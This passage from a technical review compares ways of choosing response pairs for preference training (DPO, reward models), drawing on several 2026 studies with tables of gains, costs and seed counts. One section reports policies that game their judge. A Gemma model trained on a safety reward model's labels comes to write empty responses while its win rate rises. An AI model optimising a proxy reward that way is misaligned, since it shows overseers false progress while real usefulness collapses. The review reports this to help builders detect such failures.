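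Large score gaps cause a related problem. *Avoiding exp(R) Scaling in RLHF Through Preference-Based Exploration* points out that the number of labels earlier online methods need grows exponentially with the range of the scores. With a gap of 10, the worse response wins about once in 22,000 comparisons, so ordinary labels can hardly distinguish that gap from a gap of 8. This matters most for questions with objectively correct answers. To address this, the paper bases the bonus on the probability of winning, which changes very little once a response wins almost every time.

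Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, bring the bonus closer to classical design. They represent each past comparison by the difference $\psi$ between the two responses' features and compute

$$V = \lambda I_d + \sum_s \psi_s \psi_s^\top, \qquad b = \gamma\sqrt{\psi^\top V^{-1}\psi}$$

where $I_d$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are positive constants. Apart from the missing factor $p(1-p)$, the uncertainty $b$ measures a pair's novelty in the same way as D-optimal design.

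To save computing time, the practical version applies the bonus to responses from past comparisons instead of sampling new ones. It adds $\sigma(\beta \log \rho + b)$ to the objective for each such response, where $\rho$ is the ratio of the response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. Since $b$ doesn't depend on the policy, it affects only how strongly training raises the response's probability. This effect is strongest when $\beta \log \rho + b$ is zero. For a response whose probability hasn't changed, raising $b$ from 0 to 2 weakens the effect by more than half. If training has already lowered $\beta \log \rho$ to −2, the same increase more than doubles it. The bonus thus works mainly by raising the probability of responses that training made unlikely after too few comparisons, the problem Zhang and colleagues set out to solve.

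## Testing selected pairs against random pairs

Two studies from 2026 compared training on selected pairs with training on random pairs from the same candidates, and their results differed. Melikidze and colleagues found that their new selection rules more than doubled the benefit of preference training. Oh, Lee and colleagues, in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found no consistent benefit from an older rule that made each training cycle take 20 times as long.

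### How ActiveUltraFeedback picks a pair

ActiveUltraFeedback, a pipeline by Melikidze and colleagues, starts with 30 models' responses to each prompt. An ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen reward model gives each response an estimated score and a range of plausible scores. A selection rule picks two responses, an AI judge scores both, and the higher-scoring one becomes the chosen response. After every 64 prompts, the pipeline retrains the small networks on the labels collected so far.

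Three of the tested rules come from research on dueling bandits, where a learner repeatedly compares two options and tries to find good ones without wasting many comparisons. InfoMax picks the pair with the widest plausible range for the probability that one response beats the other. Double Thompson sampling (DTS) draws a random plausible score for every response, takes the highest-scoring one, and redraws the scores until a different response comes out on top to complete the pair. MaxMinLCB takes the response with the best worst-case chance of winning and pairs it with the response against which that worst case occurs.

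The team's own two rules use the same ranges to select for pairs with a large difference in quality, following the delta learning hypothesis. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws a plausible score for each response and takes the highest-scoring one, then draws again and takes the lowest. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest gap between the top of one response's range and the bottom of the other's.

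Suppose the four answers about the blue sky have these invented ranges:

| Answer | Estimated score | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.8 to 2.2 |
| B | 1.4 | 0.2 to 2.6 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| D | −0.5 | −0.7 to −0.3 |

If every score in a range is equally likely, the rules choose as follows:

| Rule | Pair it picks |
|---|---|
| Best-versus-worst, by estimated score | A and D |
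| InfoMax | B and C |
| DTS | A and B |
| MaxMinLCB | A and B |
| DRTS | A and D three times in four, otherwise B and D |
| DeltaUCB | B and D |

DTS and MaxMinLCB compare the two answers most likely to win, which makes sense if the only goal is to find the best answer. DRTS and DeltaUCB always include the bad answer here, but they sometimes put B at the top because it might be excellent.

### What the selected pairs achieved

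Melikidze and colleagues used each rule to build a dataset from about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on each dataset with DPO and, separately, trained a reward model from the same starting point. The DPO score is an average over GSM8K, AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following and a test of truthfulness. The reward model score comes from RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. All gains are relative to the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The judge scores responses from 1 to 5, and the quality gap is the average score of the chosen responses minus that of the rejected ones.

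| Rule | Responses judged per prompt | Quality gap | DPO gain | DPO gain without AlpacaEval 2 | Reward-model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 0.96 | +0.046 | +0.036 | +0.278 |
| UltraFeedback's recipe | 4 | 0.94 | +0.036 | +0.025 | +0.287 |
| Best-versus-worst | 30 | 3.32 | +0.111 | +0.052 | +0.318 |
| DeltaQwen (Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B) | 0 | 1.63 | +0.137 | +0.077 | +0.100 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 0.51 | +0.016 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
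| DTS | 2 | 0.27 | +0.023 | +0.019 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 0.18 | +0.016 | +0.013 | +0.230 |
| DRTS | 2 | 2.78 | +0.127 | +0.083 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 2.59 | +0.120 | +0.067 | +0.339 |

The team treats differences of at least 0.008 in the DPO average and 0.02 on RewardBench 2 as significant. By that standard, DRTS and DeltaUCB beat random pairs on both measures, and the dueling-bandit rules did worse than them for DPO. DeltaQwen had the highest DPO average without any judging, but its pairs produced by far the worst reward model.

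The DPO gains follow the quality gap closely. Every rule with a gap below 1 gained less than 0.05, and every rule with a gap above 1.6 gained more than 0.1. Widening the gap beyond 1.6 brought no further improvement. The quality of the chosen response matters less here. DTS's chosen responses averaged 4.86, higher than DRTS's 4.75, but DTS's rejected responses averaged 4.58, so its pairs gave the policy little difference to learn from.

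### How much of the gain survives repetition

The team also ran each of the two new rules with five random seeds, and the average gains were lower than in the main results. The DPO gain was 0.114 for DRTS and 0.101 for DeltaUCB. The reward-model gains were 0.277 and 0.282, nearly the same as the 0.278 from random pairs. The advantage over random pairs therefore looks reliable for DPO but may not exist for the reward model on these prompts.

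Tuning probably explains part of the drop. For each rule that uses the ensemble, the team tried up to twelve combinations of settings and kept the one whose trained models scored best, choosing separately for DPO and reward models. Random and best-versus-worst pairing have no such settings. Keeping the best of twelve equally good but noisy runs would raise the score by about 1.6 standard deviations, or 0.01 in the DPO average for DRTS.

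In the repeated runs, DRTS also did about as well as best-versus-worst pairing, which gained 0.111 in its single run. On each of three other sets of prompts, best-versus-worst pairing had a higher DPO average than both new rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB. The main advantage of the new rules is that they get similar results but need only 2 responses judged instead of 30.

They may not need uncertainty estimates to do this. The frozen network came from a strong public reward model, so its features already contained a lot of information about quality. A builder could send the judge the responses with the highest and lowest estimated scores, ignoring the uncertainty ranges. None of the nine rules in the experiment matches this obvious control, since the best-versus-worst rule used the judge's own scores.

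The results also depend on the loss function. With SimPO, random pairs gained 0.166 and DRTS pairs 0.181, a difference of about one standard deviation between training runs. Random pairs with SimPO had a higher average than DRTS pairs with DPO, although most of that came from AlpacaEval 2. With IPO, another loss for training on pairs, DRTS led random pairs by 0.035. When InfoMax pairs were used with IPO, the model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 76% to almost zero.

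### Fewer labels, more generation

Models trained with DPO on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB did better than models trained on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match those trained on the original UltraFeedback dataset.

Saving labels requires more computing beforehand. Melikidze and colleagues estimate 600 GPU hours to generate all the responses, 600 to judge them, and 32 for the selection loop. A builder using random pairs would generate and judge only two responses per prompt, which would take about 80 hours. DRTS on every prompt would take about 670, because it has to generate all 30 responses before choosing a pair. DRTS on a sixth of the prompts would take about 110, which is 40% more than the full random dataset, but it would produce a better policy with 50,000 fewer comparisons. At the $2 per human comparison assumed earlier, that would save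 $100,000. The saving matters much less with an AI judge.

Nobody has confirmed these savings with human labellers. The judge was Qwen 3 235B, which agreed with UltraFeedback's labels on 77% of pairs. Labelling with a reward model instead produced significantly worse policies, even though the reward model scored much higher than the judge on RewardBench 2 (0.84 against 0.74). A labeller's benchmark score is therefore a poor substitute for testing a policy trained on its labels.

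### Entropy and wide margins

The rule that Oh and colleagues tested comes from Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*. It first looks for prompts where the policy is unsure what to write. For each prompt $x$, it samples $N$ responses and estimates the entropy of the policy's distribution:

$$H(x) \approx -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(y_n \mid x)$$

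The log probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so prompts that call for long answers tend to have higher entropy scores. The rule selects the prompts with the highest entropy, keeps their response pairs with the largest absolute implicit margins, and sends those pairs to the labeller.

The rationale for choosing pairs with wide margins, which sounds like the opposite of query selection, is that a model learns most when a label contradicts a confident prediction. If the implicit margin is 2, DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.88 when the label contradicts it and 0.12 when the label agrees. But Muldrew and colleagues restart training from the original model after every batch of labels, which resets all the margins to zero. A pair whose label contradicted one version of the model therefore starts with the same weight as any other pair when the next version is trained.

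They tested the rule on two models with about 800 million parameters, one completing film reviews and the other summarising Reddit posts. GPT-4 supplied the labels and judged the results, and each average covers nine seeds. With 512 labels, the win rates were:

| How the pipeline chose what to label | Film reviews | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 84% | 56% |
| High entropy | 84% | 58% |
| Wide implicit margin | 87% | 60% |
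| High entropy, then wide margin | 89% | 59% |

Choosing pairs by margin accounted for most of the gain over random selection. On reviews, 512 labels chosen by margin were about as good as 768 random ones. With only the first 128 labels, no selection rule had a clear advantage, because the model that ranked those pairs hadn't yet been trained on any preferences.

Yang and colleagues found the reverse: pairs with wide implicit margins did worse than random pairs. Their model had already been through a round of DPO, and they continued training it instead of restarting. Either difference could have affected the results, but neither team tested this.

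### Where random pairs were hard to beat

Oh and colleagues applied the combined rule to online DPO, where the current policy writes all the candidate responses. They trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The labels came from a small, weak reward model (DeBERTa), a strong Skywork reward model, a safety reward model (Beaver) or one of three GPT-5 models. The model that supplied the labels then compared the trained policy with its starting point. Each result is an average over three seeds.

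Training on random pairs gave a higher average win rate than training on selected pairs in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, policy and judge, including all six with GPT-5 models as judges. In one of those six, a Qwen model trained on selected pairs had a 49% win rate against its own starting point, compared with 55% when trained on random pairs.

Selection also made each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy slower, at 181 seconds compared with 9 seconds for random pairs, because the rule has to generate and score many extra responses. The extra GPU time is expensive compared with a label from a reward model but not compared with one from a person, though a rule that lowers the win rate isn't worth running in either case.

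### When a rising win rate hides a collapse

Oh and colleagues also tracked accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, and some policies became much less accurate while their win rates rose. In one run, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on Beaver's labels learned to write shorter and shorter responses. Its responses averaged 206 characters before training. After 200 steps, 10 of 16 sampled responses were empty, and by step 500 all of them were. Meanwhile, its win rate according to Beaver rose from 50% to over 70%. A Llama model trained on DeBERTa's labels answered a question about naphthalene by denying that an election had been rigged.

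These are some of the averages, with benchmark changes in percentage points:

| Policy, task and judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, selected | Benchmark change, random | Benchmark change, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, harmlessness, Beaver | 55% | 76% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Gemma 2B, harmlessness, DeBERTa | 79% | 97% | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, harmlessness, DeBERTa | 98% | 97% | −5.3 | −2.1 |
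| Qwen3 1.7B, harmlessness, GPT-5 mini | 85% | 66% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, UltraFeedback, DeBERTa | 81% | 44% | +1.1 | −9.4 |
| Gemma 2B, UltraFeedback, Skywork | 53% | 56% | −9.6 | −9.4 |

In the first two rows, selection seems to have prevented a collapse, and the team suggests it may make fragile training runs more stable. But the standard deviation in the first row was 15.9 points, which fits one run that lost 28 points and two that hardly changed. One collapse in three runs against none in three could easily be luck.

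The other results are mixed. Average losses of more than 9 points occurred in six of the 27 combinations with random pairs and in three with selected pairs. One of those three was the Llama model in the table, which had no such loss with random pairs. Five of the nine cases involved the strong Skywork judge, so a better judge doesn't rule out a large loss either.

### Why the results can differ

In a third study, Asghari and colleagues found that choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement gave better results than online training with random pairs. The three experiments differ in most of their main design choices.

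| | Melikidze and colleagues | Oh and colleagues | Asghari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 30 outside models | Current policy | Current policy |
| Best-performing or only rule | Large predicted quality gap | High entropy, then wide implicit margin | Ensemble disagreement |
| What trains the policy | The labelled pairs | The labelled pairs | A reward model, mostly on its highest- and lowest-scoring responses |
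| Main comparison | Random pairs from the same pool | Random pairs from the current policy | Offline training, with an online random version as well |
| Cost counted | Responses judged | Time per cycle | Labels |

Melikidze and colleagues found direct evidence that the pool matters. When they repeated DRTS with only the 15 largest models, the DPO gain fell from 0.112 to 0.017. The 15 smallest models gave 0.073, and a mix of the five largest and five smallest gave 0.090. A rule that selects pairs with large quality gaps needs candidates that differ in quality. Responses from a single policy probably differ less, so the rule would have fewer large gaps to select from. Nobody has tested this by running the same rule on both a mixed pool and the policy's own responses.

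*Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (Sun et al., 2026) describes alignment as a series of stages and proposes a way to find the boundaries between them. The most useful source of responses may therefore change during training, which is another reason to expect the source to matter.

The disagreement may come partly from how the labelled pairs are used. InfoMax resembles the disagreement rule in that both select the pair whose outcome the ensemble predicts with the least certainty. With identical settings, InfoMax pairs were worse than random pairs for DPO and slightly better for training a reward model, though the second difference falls just short of the team's threshold. This fits the idea that informative pairs can be poor training examples for a policy, but it is only a partial test because the team never trained a policy with the resulting reward model. InfoMax was also at an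 unusual disadvantage in the mixed pool because it kept choosing small, erratic models whose responses were hard to predict, and a pool written by one policy contains no such models.

The selection rule clearly makes a difference within one pool, as the results for the nine rules in ActiveUltraFeedback show. Oh and colleagues tested only one rule, so their result gives little evidence about ensemble disagreement or predicted quality gaps. Their rule also relied on implicit margins, which predicted the labeller's choices poorly in Yang and colleagues' experiments. A wide margin from a good reward model would be more informative, but nobody has compared the two kinds of margin in online DPO. *ActiveDPO* (Lin et al., 2026) reports that a rule that accounts for the model being trained outperforms earlier selection methods, so better rules for DPO may exist.

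Asghari and colleagues' own online version with random pairs showed that part of their reported tenfold saving comes from the choice of baseline. This removes part of the apparent conflict with the other two studies, which compare selected pairs with random ones under the same conditions. The resources each study counts affect whether a small gain is worth having, but not the win rate itself.

Oh and colleagues offer one more explanation: modern models have learned so much in pretraining that almost any preference data will do. In their own experiments, they report that selection did less to stabilise training for Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B than for Gemma 2B, which they treat as a weaker starting model. The pattern isn't consistent, though. With DeBERTa's labels on harmlessness, selection reduced the average benchmark loss by 10.7 points for Llama and 12.0 for Gemma. Xu, Parmar and colleagues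 (2026), in *CoAct*, provide further evidence on reasoning problems, where they compared random selection with a combination of entropy and uncertainty. Their version picks pairs with low certainty, the reverse of the original rule. After four rounds of 300 labels, the differences in accuracy were:

| Task | Llama 3 8B, before training | Llama 3 8B, selected minus random | Qwen3 4B, before training | Qwen3 4B, selected minus random |
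|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23.5% | +4.8 | 88.4% | +1.0 |
| MATH, competition problems | 4.6% | +1.0 | 69.2% | −0.7 |
| WebInstruct, physics | 7.7% | +5.3 | 35.9% | +8.4 |

The stronger model made the largest gain in the table, on the task where it had the most room to improve. This doesn't fit the team's conclusion that selection matters less for stronger models. Room for improvement on the task seems to explain the results better than the model's general strength, although the accuracies have no error margins and the pattern could be partly noise.

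### A test to run before adopting a rule

A builder can settle the question for one pipeline with three versions that share the same prompts, starting model, loss and labeller.

| Version | Pair that gets the label | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | The baseline |
| Best-versus-worst | The responses with the highest and lowest average scores from the reward model | The effect of a large quality gap |
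| Uncertainty rule | The pair the rule picks, using the same reward model | What the uncertainty estimate adds |

If the uncertainty rule beats random pairs but not best-versus-worst pairs, a builder can drop the ensemble. Every version should collect its first batch at random, because an uncertainty estimate is little use before the system has any labels. Each version should also get the same number of tuning runs, with settings chosen on different benchmarks from those in the final comparison.

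The comparison needs two budgets, one that gives every version the same number of labels and one that gives every version the same total cost. Under the second, the random version can buy more labels with the money it saves on selection. With the prices assumed earlier for Claude Opus 5.5 and 16 candidates per prompt, 5,000 selected labels cost as much as 11,500 random ones. With human labels at $2 each, 5,000 selected labels cost as much as 5,120 random ones. When the labels come from an AI judge, a selection rule can easily beat random pairs under the first budget and lose to them under the second.

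The test should use about as many labels as the builder will. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* tested its criterion with 175 labels because selection is most valuable when labels are scarce. An advantage at that scale may disappear by 50,000 labels. Comparing checkpoints saved at several points during training shows whether the versions are converging.

How many seeds are enough depends on the noise. If $s$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\Delta$ is the smallest difference worth acting on, then each version needs about

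$$n = \frac{8s^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs for a difference of that size to equal two standard errors. With the spread of 0.006 that Melikidze and colleagues measured for DRTS, three runs can resolve a difference of 0.01. If win rates vary by 3 points between runs, resolving a 3-point difference takes eight. Rare collapses need more runs still, since three seeds have a 73% chance of missing a failure that happens one time in ten. The builder should look at every run separately, because an average can hide one collapse or make a sound method look bad.

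The final comparison should use human ratings of a few hundred responses and a judge that neither labelled nor helped select the pairs. During training, the builder should track response length, the share of empty responses, and accuracy on a few tasks unrelated to the preference data. Checking 16 responses at step 200 would have given enough reason to stop the Gemma run.
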